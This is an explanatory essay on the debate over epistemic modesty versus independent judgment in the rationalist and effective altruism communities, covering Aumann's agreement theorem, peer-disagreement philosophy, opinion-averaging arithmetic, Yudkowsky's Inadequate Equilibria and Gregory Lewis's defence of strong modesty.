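# Epistemic modesty versus independent judgment in the rationalist and effective altruism communities

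## What disagreement tells you: the theory before 2017

Epistemic modesty means basing your confidence in a claim more on the views of peers and experts than on your own reading of the arguments. Rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities, have argued about it for some twenty years. The rationalists gathered from 2006 around the blog Overcoming Bias, and later around its offshoot LessWrong, to study probability and cognitive bias in the hope of reasoning better. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out where money and careers do the most good. People in both groups hold opinions that most experts reject, so they need a view on when that is justified. The best-known exchange came in 2017, when the rationalist writer Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked what he called modest epistemology and the effective altruist Gregory Lewis defended a strong version of modesty.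 Most of the theory they argued about was developed earlier.

Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $28, and the other gets $31. They read the same bill, and over the years each has been right about as often as the other. How sure should the first friend now be that the answer is $28?

Her credence is the probability she gives to a claim. Before she heard her friend's answer, her credence in "$28 is right" was, say, 0.9. That was her independent impression, based only on her own calculation. Her all-things-considered view is what she believes after counting her friend's answer as evidence. The friend is her epistemic peer, someone as likely as she is to be right about this kind of question, while an accountant at the table would be an epistemic superior. If she checks the addition again, she is taking the inside view, which means judging the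 case by its details. She takes the outside view if she asks how often people like the two of them turn out right when they disagree.

### Aumann's theorem

Nearly everyone in this debate starts from the game theorist Robert Aumann's four-page paper *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A prior is a credence before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the credence afterwards. The theorem assumes that both people are ideal Bayesians, who revise their credences exactly as probability theory requires. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, since each person must know the other's posterior, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

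The proof is short enough that Aumann called the result mathematically trivial. The two people's common knowledge narrows the world to a set of possible states. In every state in that set, the first person has the same credence, x, whatever their private evidence. Someone with the first person's prior who knew only that the true state was in the set should therefore also have credence x, because an average of x's is x. The same reasoning gives credence y for someone with the second person's prior and the same information. Since the two people have the same prior, x equals y.

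Aumann gave a small example of why the endless regress matters. There are four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, and the question is whether the true one is "a or d". The first person can tell only whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}. The second can tell only whether it is in {a, b, c} or is d. If the true state is a, the first person's credence is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, yet they still disagree, and neither has made a mistake. This is possible because the second person can't rule out c, and if the state were c, the first couldn't tell it from d and so wouldn't know whether the second's credence was 1/3 or 1. They reach agreement if they announce their credences in turn. The second announces 1/3, which rules out d for both of them. The first then repeats 1/2. He would have said 0 if the state were c, so the second rules out c as well and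 moves to 1/2.

Aumann also showed that a probability estimate can leave out how much evidence is behind it. Suppose two people with no idea of a coin's bias each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. If each knows the other tossed once, both move to 1/2 after sharing their estimates. But three heads and a tail would also have led to an estimate of 2/3. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, each has some reason to rely on his own estimate, and they must share and revise their estimates further before they agree.

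Aumann noted that people who respect each other "disagree heartily" all the time, and that this might count against the assumption of common priors. He did not think this settled the matter, since each person may suspect the other of systematic bias.

The economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) found in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that the result needs a common prior but can do without most of its other assumptions. They imagine John and Mary at two windows, watching a car speed off and estimating its age. John and Mary don't need to know each other's exact estimates, as long as they are mutually aware that John's is at least as high as Mary's. A small chance that they have misunderstood each other allows only a small difference between their estimates. They can even have many biases, provided some part of each of them allows for errors in the rest of the mind, as a sensible chief executive does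 with reports from unreliable staff.

Their argument also provides a test for real conversations. If John is making full use of what Mary tells him, she can't predict whether his next estimate will be above or below the one she has just given. Real people predict this easily. If John says six years and Mary says three, Mary can safely bet that John's next figure will be above three.

Cowen and Hanson's explanation is that people have self-favoring priors, meaning that each person believes, before seeing any evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People object to such self-favoring in others, so Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreement dishonest, by which they mean that people break a standard they hold others to, not that they lie about what they believe. They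 also roughly estimate that if one person in ten thousand were free of this fault, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs should have found each other and stopped having such disagreements. They knew of no such pair, apart from cult-like or fan-like relationships.

The weak step in this argument is inferring what standard of rationality people accept from what they complain about. A complaint about a judge who sits in his own case is weak evidence about anybody's theory of priors. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, argued more directly that people can't justify a disagreement just by saying that their priors differ. Suppose Mary thinks nature could just as easily have given her John's prior and him hers. Then she has no reason to treat her own as the better guide, and if both of them see it that way, their priors should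 match. To keep different priors, they have to disagree about where the priors came from. On the other side, the philosopher Harvey Lederman argued in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that the usual case for common priors supports only the claim that rational people do in fact reason from the same starting point, not that they know this about each other, still less that it is common knowledge.

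### Equal weight or steadfast

Philosophers mostly studied the problem without using the theorem. They asked what you should do when a peer has seen all your evidence and still disagrees.

Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defended the equal weight view, on which you should think your peer is as likely to be right as you are. His main argument concerns a horse race. You and a friend, equally good at judging finishes, disagree about which horse won. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right. If the two of you kept disagreeing over a long series of races, and nobody ever told you the results, you would end up almost certain that your friend was the worse judge. Your only evidence would be that she kept disagreeing with you. Elga thinks this is absurd, and his argument is hard to answer.

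On the steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your opinion when a peer disagrees. In 2005 Thomas Kelly defended a version that Elga calls the right-reasons view: if the evidence supports your conclusion and you read it correctly, you may keep your conclusion, and your peer should revise theirs. Kelly is right that the two peers' positions aren't symmetrical, since at most one of them has read the evidence correctly. But the view doesn't help much as advice, because both peers believe they read it correctly, and they can't find out who did by comparing conclusions.

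The equal weight view has problems too. If the second friend in the restaurant had answered $280 instead of $31, for a modest dinner, surely you wouldn't have to give that answer even odds. Elga agrees, and refines the view to allow for this. On the refined view, your confidence in your answer should match how likely you would have thought yourself, before doing the sum, to be right if a disagreement arose in these circumstances. The circumstances include your friend's answer seeming insane to you, and people in that position are usually right to trust their own answer. But if your friend finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has been right in half of such past disagreements, you should again give your answer even odds.

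A harder worry is that the equal weight view seems to rule out opinions on anything controversial, because everyone has clever friends who disagree with them. Elga answers that most of those friends aren't peers. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and withholding treatment from dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable on it as she is. This saves the equal weight view from an absurd conclusion, but it means that on tangled questions, where most disputes occur, you pick your peers partly by whether they already agree with you. A rule about how to weigh peers' opinions then makes little difference.

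Elga accepts that if 99 people you consider genuine peers in arithmetic get one answer and you get another, your own careful work should count for about a hundredth of the total.

### The arithmetic of combining opinions

Giving equal weight to two people's views sometimes means averaging their credences. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are peers who have discussed everything they know about whether a tree is an oak. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. A bystander who knew nothing about trees would have no reason to favor either of them and would settle on 0.6, and so should they.

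Now suppose that they haven't talked. Both began at 0.5 and each then found separate evidence. Averaging is now the wrong method, because there are two bodies of evidence to add together. The right method uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

combined odds = (Adam's odds × Beatrice's odds) ÷ prior odds

Adam's credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, and Beatrice's 0.4 is odds of 2 to 3. With prior odds of 1 to 1, multiplying these gives 8 to 3, a credence of about 0.73. The difference between shared and independent evidence is starker when the two agree. If both are at 0.8 on the same evidence, they should stay there, but if their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1 and both should move to about 0.94.

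Even this formula can fail, as in a case raised in 2006 by Hal Finney, a programmer who wrote for Overcoming Bias. Somebody flips two coins out of sight, shows one to you and the other to me, and asks each of us to estimate the chance that both are heads. Both are, so we each see a head and say 1/2. Although we agree, we should both now move to 1, because anyone who had seen a tail would have said 0. Averaging leaves us at 1/2. The odds formula, starting from a prior of 1/4, only reaches 3/4, because it assumes that our observations are independent if the claim is false. Here they aren't, because when the coins are not both heads, we can't both have seen a head. In a variant of Finney's, the first coin is known to land heads 60% of the time. The two estimates are then 50% and 60%, and both people should again move to 100%. So learning of a disagreement can properly move you past the other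 person's estimate, or further away from it.

The case for averaging gets stronger with more people, up to a point. Suppose many people guess the number of sweets in a jar, and their errors are independent and center on zero. The typical error of the average is one person's typical error divided by the square root of the number of guesses. Averaging ten guesses therefore cuts the typical error to about a third of one person's, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

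That depends on the errors being independent. People read the same newspapers and share the same blind spots. If any two people's errors have correlation ρ, and one person's typical error is σ, then the average of n guesses has a typical error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between people's errors (ρ) is 0.3, averaging ten guesses leaves 61% of one person's error. Averaging a hundred leaves 55%, and adding more never lowers it noticeably. The hundred guesses together are about as accurate as three independent ones. A large consensus can therefore be much weaker evidence than its size suggests.

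Deference, which is adopting a view because someone else holds it, makes this worse. In an example Lewis used in 2017, Adam's independent impression is 0.8, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 0.4, so the average is 0.53. If Beatrice has already met Adam halfway and reports 0.6, Charlie averages 0.8, 0.6 and his own 0.4 and gets 0.6, which counts Adam's impression one and a half times.

Suppose more people arrive, each with an impression of 0.4, and each averages it with every opinion already reported. The fourth person averages 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 and gets 0.6, as does everyone after that. By the tenth person, nine out of ten have an impression of 0.4 and the average impression is 0.44, yet everyone but Adam reports 0.6. This is an information cascade, in which people copy one another, so one person's evidence counts many times. Their only mistake is treating the reports as independent.

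The remedy is to report your actual belief separately from the belief you would have had if other people's disagreement had not persuaded you. *Naming beliefs* (Finney 2008) discusses Rolf Nelson's complaint that there was no good term for the second kind. Finney thought it was arguably the more useful one to share, even for people who mean to follow the majority.

### The argument on Overcoming Bias

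Hanson started the blog in late November 2006, as he recalls in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, and within weeks he and Yudkowsky were arguing there about modesty. Yudkowsky opposed the claim that two people who know they disagree about a fact, and have talked over their reasons, should each keep moving toward the other until they agree. He did not dispute Aumann's proof, but he objected that it does not show that agreeing makes people accurate. Accurate maps of a city will match, but you can also draw five matching maps in your living room with the curtains closed. Ideal Bayesians agree because each is trying to be accurate, so people who aim for agreement instead may reach it without being accurate.

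Yudkowsky supported this with two examples. In the first, a creationist proposes that you both move to 50% confidence in evolution. This would improve the pair's average accuracy, but Yudkowsky asked whether it would improve yours. In the second, a Verizon customer works his way up through five levels of support staff, all of whom insist that 0.002 dollars and 0.002 cents are the same. Yudkowsky thought the customer plainly should not doubt his arithmetic, though he admitted he could not fully explain what entitles the customer to be so sure.

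Hanson replied that people constantly have the impression that the other side is obviously wrong, and that this impression is very unreliable. He argued that people should invoke it less often than they feel inclined to, unless they have some reason to think it misleads them less than it misleads others. He added that the Verizon story had reached them because the customer was right, and that in most such disputes the company is probably right. Neither man really answered the other. Yudkowsky had shown that in some cases it would be silly to change your view at all, and Hanson had shown that feeling sure is a poor way to identify those cases.

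Finney took the modest side further than Hanson did. In March 2007 he proposed "philosophical majoritarianism", the idea that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is a better guide to the truth than one's own judgment. In *Believing in the Majority* (2007), a blog post from the same day, a reader guessed that he meant it as a thought experiment. Hanson replied in *Challenges of Majoritarianism* with awkward questions, such as whether to average probabilities arithmetically or geometrically, whether to count babies or people who don't understand the question, and what to do if the average differs from the view of relevant experts or a busy betting market. Answering any of these requires the individual judgment that the rule was meant to replace. Yudkowsky pointed out that most people aren't majoritarians, and asked why Finney, who was content to overrule them on that, shouldn't also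 overrule them on God.

Finney himself conceded a limit to the argument in *Modesty in a Disagreeable World*. Someone who keeps disagreeing with people after talking to them is irrational or dishonest, or thinks the others are, so Aumann's theorem no longer applies to a conversation with him. Since nearly everyone keeps disagreeing with somebody, the theorem doesn't apply to most real arguments. The case for modesty then has to rest on symmetry between peers and on the averaging of errors.

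Nick Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* (2013) was the last major proposal before 2017. It recommended believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people, rather than all of humanity, would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. Beckstead called their shared standards "elite common sense". He recommended identifying these people by signs that many others would accept, such as academic or business success, rather than by who impresses you, because the people who impress you tend to share your blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggested the top tenth of people with an Ivy League or equivalent education. He also recommended deferring to specialists on subjects where this group would, such as physics.

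Beckstead gave people's conclusions more weight than their stated reasons. His example was a Javanese folk remedy for night blindness. Healers dripped the juice of roasted lamb's liver into a child's eyes, then fed the child the rest of the liver, though nobody regarded eating it as part of the treatment. The remedy worked because liver is rich in vitamin A, but anyone who judged it by the official explanation would have rejected it. Beckstead conceded that some very successful people do the reverse. The hedge fund founder Ray Dalio, for example, wrote that he never cared much about others' conclusions, only about the reasoning behind them.

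This prior leaves more room for dissent than Finney's rule. You may disagree with what the elite now think if you expect that they would change their minds given your evidence. Anyone with a pet theory will expect that too easily, so Beckstead wanted people to test it by trying to persuade a wide range of impressive people. The test requires convincing them, not just winning the argument, since a brilliant creationist could out-argue an ordinary high school student who believes in evolution, and the student should hardly change his mind. Beckstead admitted that the test is hard to apply when impressive people won't listen. He suspected that his framework was weakest there, and also where a bet against conventional wisdom has little downside, a huge potential upside and an early result.

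## Yudkowsky's case against modest epistemology, 2017

Yudkowsky opened his short book *Inadequate Equilibria*, posted online in late 2017, with a story about trusting his own judgment over a central bank's. In a footnote to an earlier paper about AI, he had called Japan's monetary policy deranged. He thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars. A friend he calls John asked how he could claim to know this. Macroeconomists have little data and a poor record of prediction, and Japan's slump had other plausible causes, such as an aging population. Yudkowsky was not an economist, and John had already caught him in mistakes about diet and the pace of AI.

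Yudkowsky gave the name "modest epistemology" to the family of arguments that John's question brought to mind: surely the professionals know something you don't, and who are you to think otherwise? (John himself rejects such arguments.)

### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky took the criticism from economists with blogs, chiefly Scott Sumner, rather than working it out himself. He had seen some of these bloggers make correct predictions, and their reasoning made sense to him as far as he could follow it.

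Yudkowsky also argued that a blogger could be right and the Bank of Japan wrong because no one had both the power and a financial incentive to correct the Bank's mistake. Its governors get no bonus if the economy grows, and nobody else can set Japan's money supply. Investors who spot the mistake can't profit from it, because share prices already reflect it. The mistake can therefore last for years even if many people see it.

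Less than a month after the exchange with John, the Bank got a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that output had been falling before this and that real growth was 2.3% immediately afterwards. He took this as confirmation.

In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, checked Yudkowsky's claim about the Bank of Japan against economic data. Japan's real output had been growing before the bank changed its policy in 2013, and it continued to grow at roughly the same pace, about 1% a year, through 2017. Inflation stayed low. Scott Sumner replied that he still thought the policy had raised output for a while, and that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. But Sumner thought Yudkowsky's figure of "trillions of dollars" in lost growth was excessive.

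The Bank's later verdict is closer to Sumner's. In *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, a speech he gave as the Bank's governor, Ueda (2024) said the easing had helped end deflation in the mid-2010s, alongside government spending and a stronger world economy. Leika Kihara of Reuters reported the Bank's estimate that the stimulus raised GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% on average. Japan's GDP is around $5 trillion, so that is $65 billion to $90 billion a year, or somewhat less than a trillion dollars over a decade. A bolder policy might have done more. Kihara and Yamazaki (2024) reported in *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy* that the Bank conceded its easing had not been enough to anchor inflation at 2%.

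Yudkowsky was probably right that monetary policy was too tight, but he was probably wrong about how much this cost, and events had not confirmed his view, though he claimed they had.

Even a complete success would have been weak evidence against modesty because, as a reader pointed out when the chapter first appeared, a modest person could have agreed with Yudkowsky about Japan. If the Bank's incentives are poor, a modest person can defer instead to outside economists with good records. Yudkowsky found while writing the book that several of these economists, including Nobel laureates, agreed with him. A proper test would need a case where he trusted his own amateur analysis over the Bank's and no expert agreed with him. Yudkowsky anticipated some of this objection. He called the example cherry-picked and admitted that a government is only ever likely to try the most respectable of his ideas.

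### Efficient, exploitable, adequate

The argument about incentives is the better part of the book, and it doesn't depend on the example of Japan. Yudkowsky used three terms to work out when an apparent mistake by society should make you doubt yourself.

A price is efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way it will move on average. Microsoft's share price is efficient relative to almost everyone because thousands of well-paid people are looking for errors in it, and anyone who finds one can make a lot of money by trading on it, which corrects the price.

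A market is exploitable if you can profit from its errors. Some inefficient markets can't be exploited. Houses in a boom town may be obviously overpriced, but you can't bet against a particular house, so the people who see this can only stay away while the optimists bid against each other. A house that was obviously too cheap would sell at once. It is therefore hard to make money in such a market, though easy to lose it by overpaying. Yudkowsky found a similar case during the 2016 presidential election, when one betting site gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning and another gave her 80%. After fees, taxes and an $850 limit on the bet, he could expect to make little more than $30, which is why the gap persisted.

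Adequacy extends the idea to things other than money. A part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every obvious opportunity to do so. Yudkowsky's toy example is a field where researchers want citations and funders want prestige. Somebody will do any project that offers enough of both. A project that would save many lives cheaply but brings neither can go undone for decades, even if it is obvious. One altruistic researcher can't fix this, because no funder will pay for the work.

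The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who reviewed the book warmly that November, drew the practical line well. A random blogger might be right that the Bank of Japan's policy is insane, since even insiders who agreed would struggle to change it. The same blogger is very unlikely to be right that IBM's stock is mispriced. (Aaronson also took it that the blogger had turned out to be right about Japan.)

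One of the three causes to which Yudkowsky traced inadequacy is that the people who make a decision sometimes gain nothing by making it well. For example, science needs large studies that check earlier results, but journals and universities reward discoveries, so a researcher who spends years confirming somebody else's finding gets little credit.

Sometimes the people who know the truth can't get others to believe them. Economists illustrate this with used cars. A sound car is worth $10,000, but buyers who fear a hidden fault will offer only $8,000. Some honest sellers give up, which leaves a worse mix of cars and even warier buyers. Yudkowsky thought something like this had happened with babies who need intravenous feeding. For decades, hospitals used a formula whose only fat was soybean oil. It damaged some babies' livers, and 18 of 49 such babies who stayed on soybean oil died or needed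 a transplant, compared with 4 of 42 who got fish oil. The few people who understood this sounded to the public like everyone else who demands urgent attention. American regulators approved the fish oil in 2018.

Sometimes people are stuck in an arrangement that none of them can leave on their own. Buyers use the classified-ads site Craigslist because the sellers are there, and sellers use it because the buyers are. They would all gain by moving together to a better site, but whoever moved first would find it empty. Economists call this a bad equilibrium, which is where *Inadequate Equilibria* gets its title. In his review, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander called the book a work of theodicy, an attempt to explain why there is so much evil in the world if the invisible hand made it.

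This kind of analysis is easy to do badly. One reader of the first chapter was wondering whether to fly new iPhones to Argentina and sell them there at a profit. He had a plausible explanation for why nobody else was doing it, which was that few people both spoke fluent Spanish and were willing to queue outside an Apple Store at three in the morning. An Argentine replied that he had looked into this for other electronics, and that import duties and sales tax probably wiped out the profit. Yudkowsky warned in a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, that seeing the same thing everywhere you look is a kind of blindness. But he had no way to tell a good explanation based on incentives from a merely plausible one, apart from trying the idea.

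### More light

Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns every winter. An hour a day in front of a light box hadn't helped her, but a winter stay in Chile had. Yudkowsky then thought of using more light, and hung 130 LED bulbs in their home for about $600. He could find no published study of the idea, but considered this little evidence against it, because he didn't expect medical researchers to have tested even the first idea that occurred to him. Brienne's symptoms mostly went away in the first winter, and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. He thought other people with stubborn cases should try it, though he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably.

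The book led to a randomized trial, which Yudkowsky helped get funded. In *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2021) gave 30 patients enough bulbs to flood a room at home with light for at least six hours a day. Another 32 sat in front of a standard light box for half an hour each morning. After four weeks, scores on a symptom scale had fallen by an average of 11.6 points in the bright-room group and 13.2 in the light-box group, a difference too small to mean much in a trial of that size. Patients whose rooms were brighter than the median improved by 16.7 points, and the rest by 8.9. More light may therefore work better, but this evidence comes from an exploratory analysis of 30 people.

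The trial suggests that flooding a room with light works about as well as a light box. At home, Yudkowsky had seen bright rooms help someone whom a light box had failed, but the trial didn't test this because the researchers didn't select such patients. Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, have since planned a trial of lamps that imitate the sun's parallel rays.

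Medicine had not entirely overlooked the idea. Sandkühler and colleagues found earlier studies of brightly lit rooms in clinics, but none that compared them with light boxes. They suspected that cost was the reason, since this much light was very expensive before LEDs became cheap. That explanation fits the facts about as well as a failure of civilization does.

Yudkowsky didn't need to think he knew better than doctors to hang up light bulbs. The bulbs were cheap and the possible benefit was large, so even a small chance of success justified trying them. Someone who fully accepted epistemic modesty could have done the same, and Beckstead had already identified such bets as a weakness in his own framework.

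### Reasoning about your own reasoning

Yudkowsky begins his philosophical argument by asking how you would design a brain to handle its own flaws if you expected it to have some.

In Yudkowsky's view, a brain should spend most of its time on the subject itself, such as Japan's interest rates, and less on asking how reliable it and other people are. It should judge itself and others by the same standards. Someone who made excuses for a bad belief last Tuesday should expect to do so again this Tuesday, just as they would expect it of anyone else. The brain could still conclude that some people are more reliable than others, and it should adjust its trust in them as it sees how their judgments turn out.

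Yudkowsky also appealed to the rule of probability that you should use all the evidence you have. By this rule, if you have studied cognitive biases and practiced correcting for them, you should ask how accurate people like that are, not how accurate people are in general. Yudkowsky thought that modest people throw this information away when they argue that a crackpot is also proud of his methods, so your pride in yours counts for nothing. Somebody once put this objection to him as "But then what do you say to the Republican?" He answered that no advice about thinking can be safe from misuse by fools, just as no programming language can stop people from writing bad code.

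Yudkowsky is right that a fact about yourself should change your opinion of yourself only as far as it separates good reasoners from bad ones, but this rule supports his case less than he wanted. For example, if 30% of good reasoners and 20% of bad ones have studied biases, and you started at even odds of being a good reasoner, then having studied biases raises your probability to 60%. Nobody knows the real percentages. Yudkowsky's evidence that studying biases had helped him was mostly his own experience of it, and crackpots have the same kind of evidence.

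### Rule M

Yudkowsky complained that advocates of modesty never stated their theory precisely, so he wrote his own version and called it Rule M. Under Rule M, you put yourself in a very broad class, such as people who think their way of reasoning is better than average. This class includes people who trust the Bible, Mohammed or Bayes's rule. You find out how often its members are wrong and conclude that you are wrong equally often. You may not argue that your own part of the class does better, because most of the others would say the same about theirs.

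He then argued that the rule has absurd results. Most people believe in God, so under the rule it seems you should too. A man who had told Yudkowsky to treat his brain as one randomly assigned receiver among many rejected this conclusion, saying "Just no." Yudkowsky asked why he couldn't also say "just no" to the interpretations of quantum mechanics he rejected. You could count only the opinions of leading scientists, who are mostly atheists, but then a believer could count only those of priests.

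Next he imagined the first superintelligent AI. Many people have believed they were far more intelligent than any other human, and so far all of them have been wrong. Under Rule M, the AI should conclude that it is a patient in a psychiatric hospital.

The last case is about dreamers, who usually think they are awake. Yudkowsky supposed that people are asleep about a third of the time that they think they are awake. Under Rule M, you should believe there is about a one in three chance that you are asleep now. This is the best of the three cases because the mistake is so clear. You have evidence that dreamers mostly lack, such as an orderly memory of how you got here, and you may use it even though a dreamer who tried to reason the same way would get the wrong answer.

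These cases defeat any form of modesty that requires picking a broad class of people and ignoring everything else. Finney's majoritarianism is the nearest real example, though even he allowed exceptions for good and convincing reasons. Elga's equal weight view survives because it takes account of the circumstances of a disagreement, and Beckstead's proposal survives because he asked what a particular group of people would think if they had your evidence. One reader of the chapter said that most modest people do settle on a fairly wide class, such as people who have studied the subject, and stick with it.

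But the point about priests still counts against all of them, because you have to trust your own judgment to decide who the experts are.

### The forecasting challenge

Yudkowsky wrote that he would take modesty very seriously if he saw modest people outperforming him and others. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum responded by asking whether he had thought of entering one of the forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, was paying for. The reader understood the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on these tournaments to show that a careful average of many people's forecasts beats almost every individual, and that the few who beat it are mostly lucky.

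Another reader thought this missed the point. Tetlock had also found superforecasters, who do better than other people year after year. On Yudkowsky's view, such people should exist and should be able to know that they are superforecasters. He could also agree that an average of several superforecasters beats any one of them. And like Tetlock, he doesn't need to be a superforecaster to be right about how to reason.

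A commenter called Halffull pointed out that pushing the average of ordinary people's forecasts further from 50% makes it more accurate, but doing the same to superforecasters' forecasts makes them less accurate. The first reader thought superforecasters had already made this adjustment by listening to each other, since people who reach the same forecast from separate evidence should both become more confident. Halffull replied that superforecasters might equally have reached their bolder forecasts by ignoring everybody else.

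The tournament results are consistent with both views. They show that some people are better judges than others, which no serious defender of modesty denies, and that these people can learn this from their scores. Yudkowsky's training in cognitive biases is a poor substitute for a score. But as one reader noted, modest and immodest people mostly disagree about questions on which hardly anybody has a track record.

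### When Yudkowsky deferred

Yudkowsky does sometimes defer to others, and he explained how he came to do so. He and his colleague Anna Salamon wanted to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they can't get back. Yudkowsky wanted to write a careful script that local LessWrong groups could use, while Salamon wanted to find some volunteers, improvise a session and see what happened. He explained his reasons, and she understood them but still disagreed. He went ahead anyway. The script took a couple of months and was, by his own standards, a miserable failure.

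Yudkowsky already accepted that Salamon could be right when he was wrong, but he was surprised that she had been right after hearing his whole case, in a situation where his usual way of judging who to trust had favored himself. He concluded that he was no better than she was at telling which of them was thinking more clearly. He said the conditions of Cowen and Hanson's version of Aumann's theorem really hold in that situation. He became reluctant to disagree with her, and similarly reluctant to disagree with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He didn't treat people in general this way, because he thought the world would look very different if the average person were Salamon or Bostrom.

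Yudkowsky argued that modesty wouldn't have helped him, because with only two people involved there was no majority to follow, and an outsider would have said that he had the better record as a teacher of rationality. That is a fair argument against the kinds of modesty that defer to numbers or reputation, but it doesn't work against the equal weight view. If he had treated Salamon as a peer, he would have given her plan even odds of being better, and since hers took an afternoon and his took two months, they would have tried hers first.

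Yudkowsky left his psychological explanation of modesty until near the end of the book, because he thought people should show that an idea is wrong before speculating about why others believe it. Part of his explanation was anxiety about failure, which keeps people from trying things even when they have little to lose. The rest was what he called status regulation, the urge to rebuke anyone who claims more than their position entitles them to. People who feel this urge strongly hear "the Bank of Japan is wrong" as "I am more important than the Bank of Japan."

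Yudkowsky had seen the effect in an effective altruist who was starting a company. He asked the founder how large the company could become and what it would take to get there. The founder wouldn't give an estimate, because companies in a related industry were mostly small and he saw no reason to expect his to do better. Yudkowsky thought the product was too different for the comparison to be useful, and that the founder was reluctant because thinking about success felt immodest.

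This may describe some modest people well, but it doesn't help settle whether they are right. The other side's motives are just as easy to explain, since people enjoy believing that they see further than the experts do.

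## Lewis's case for strong modesty, 2017, and later revisions

Gregory Lewis posted his defense of modesty on October 29, 2017, while Yudkowsky's book was coming out online. He begins with a mother who plans to bet that Google's share price will crash. Her family could argue with her about Google, but they could also point out that she would be betting against hedge funds, that most day traders make little money, and that everyone else at home thinks it's a bad idea. Yudkowsky would agree with the family, since he thought hardly anyone could outguess the price of a big company's shares.

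Lewis argues for strong modesty, in practice as well as in theory. He holds that in virtually all cases the credences of your peers and superiors should dominate your own. You can still form an independent impression, but your conviction should count for no more than any single peer's.

### One vote each

Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. In his example, Adam and Beatrice disagree about whether a tree is an oak, even after sharing all they know. Adam puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4, and a bystander, Oliver, settles on 0.6. Lewis argues that over ten thousand such trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by leaning toward either of them. Adam and Beatrice know that they are peers, so they should do the same. The leaf shapes persuade Adam but not Beatrice. Neither understands the other's reaction, and neither has any reason to think the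 other is the one missing something.

Adam might reply that he has looked at the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Lewis answers that Adam's 0.8 already reflects everything he saw. If Adam averages it with Beatrice's number and then raises the result because the leaves look so much like oak leaves, he has counted the leaves twice.

That is right as long as the leaves are Adam's only evidence. But suppose he notices during the argument that Beatrice has mixed up oaks and beeches. He has now learned something about her reliability today that neither of their credences took into account, so he can move back toward 0.8 without counting any evidence twice.

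Lewis also thinks Adam and Beatrice should average their credences when they have exchanged only those and not their reasons. This is wrong, because peers who each reach 0.8 on separate evidence should both go up to about 0.94. He partly concedes this in his footnotes, where he cites Finney's coins, admits that straight averaging doesn't quite work, and says a better formula will give much the same results. With the correction, Adam and Beatrice should still end up with the same credence, but it need not lie between the two they started with.

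Lewis extends the argument to larger groups by imagining a population of perfect reasoners who all hold the same correct credence. Overnight they lose some of their intelligence and knowledge, acquire various biases, and forget what they believed, so in the morning they disagree. To recover their original credence, each of them should look at what everyone now believes. If the least impaired people tend to have higher credences, the others should raise their own, perhaps beyond anyone's current view. Lewis thinks real people are in much the same position. A reader on LessWrong replied that this assumes people's errors scatter around the truth, and that most of the essay argued for modesty given that assumption, not for the assumption itself. If people shared the same errors, the whole population would be wrong in the same direction.

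Lewis argues that you should defer to an expert rather than split the difference. He compares your brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds practically nothing to what you know about the time.

### "How are you better?"

Lewis reduces this to a rough rule for everyday use. He says that, however the arguments look to them, people should find the plausible class of experts on a question, believe those experts if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't.

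The rule is hardest on people who have done some reading. Someone who studies macroeconomics for several months and becomes a confident neo-Keynesian has taken one side of a dispute among people who have studied the subject for decades. One more amateur on that side gives an outsider like Oliver almost no reason to change his view, and Lewis says it should give the amateur almost none either.

When a poll asked 38 American economists whether a higher minimum wage would cost low-skilled workers jobs, they split about evenly, and overall they leaned in favor of raising it. Introductory economics seems to provide a decisive argument against the minimum wage, which is that employers will fire workers whose labor is worth less than the minimum, and both will lose. The economists all know this argument, so they presumably also know of other considerations that bear on the question.

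People often get around the rule by explaining why the experts are biased or incompetent. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" A profession may have a poor record of prediction, but you probably have no record at all. Ideology may distort economics, but it distorts amateur economics too. Even a bias that affects only the experts may not put you ahead of them. Drug companies want favorable results, for example, but these are easier to get if the drug works. And if you could show that professional philosophers are hopeless on consciousness, you would still have to account for all the intelligent people outside universities who have thought about it and don't share your view.

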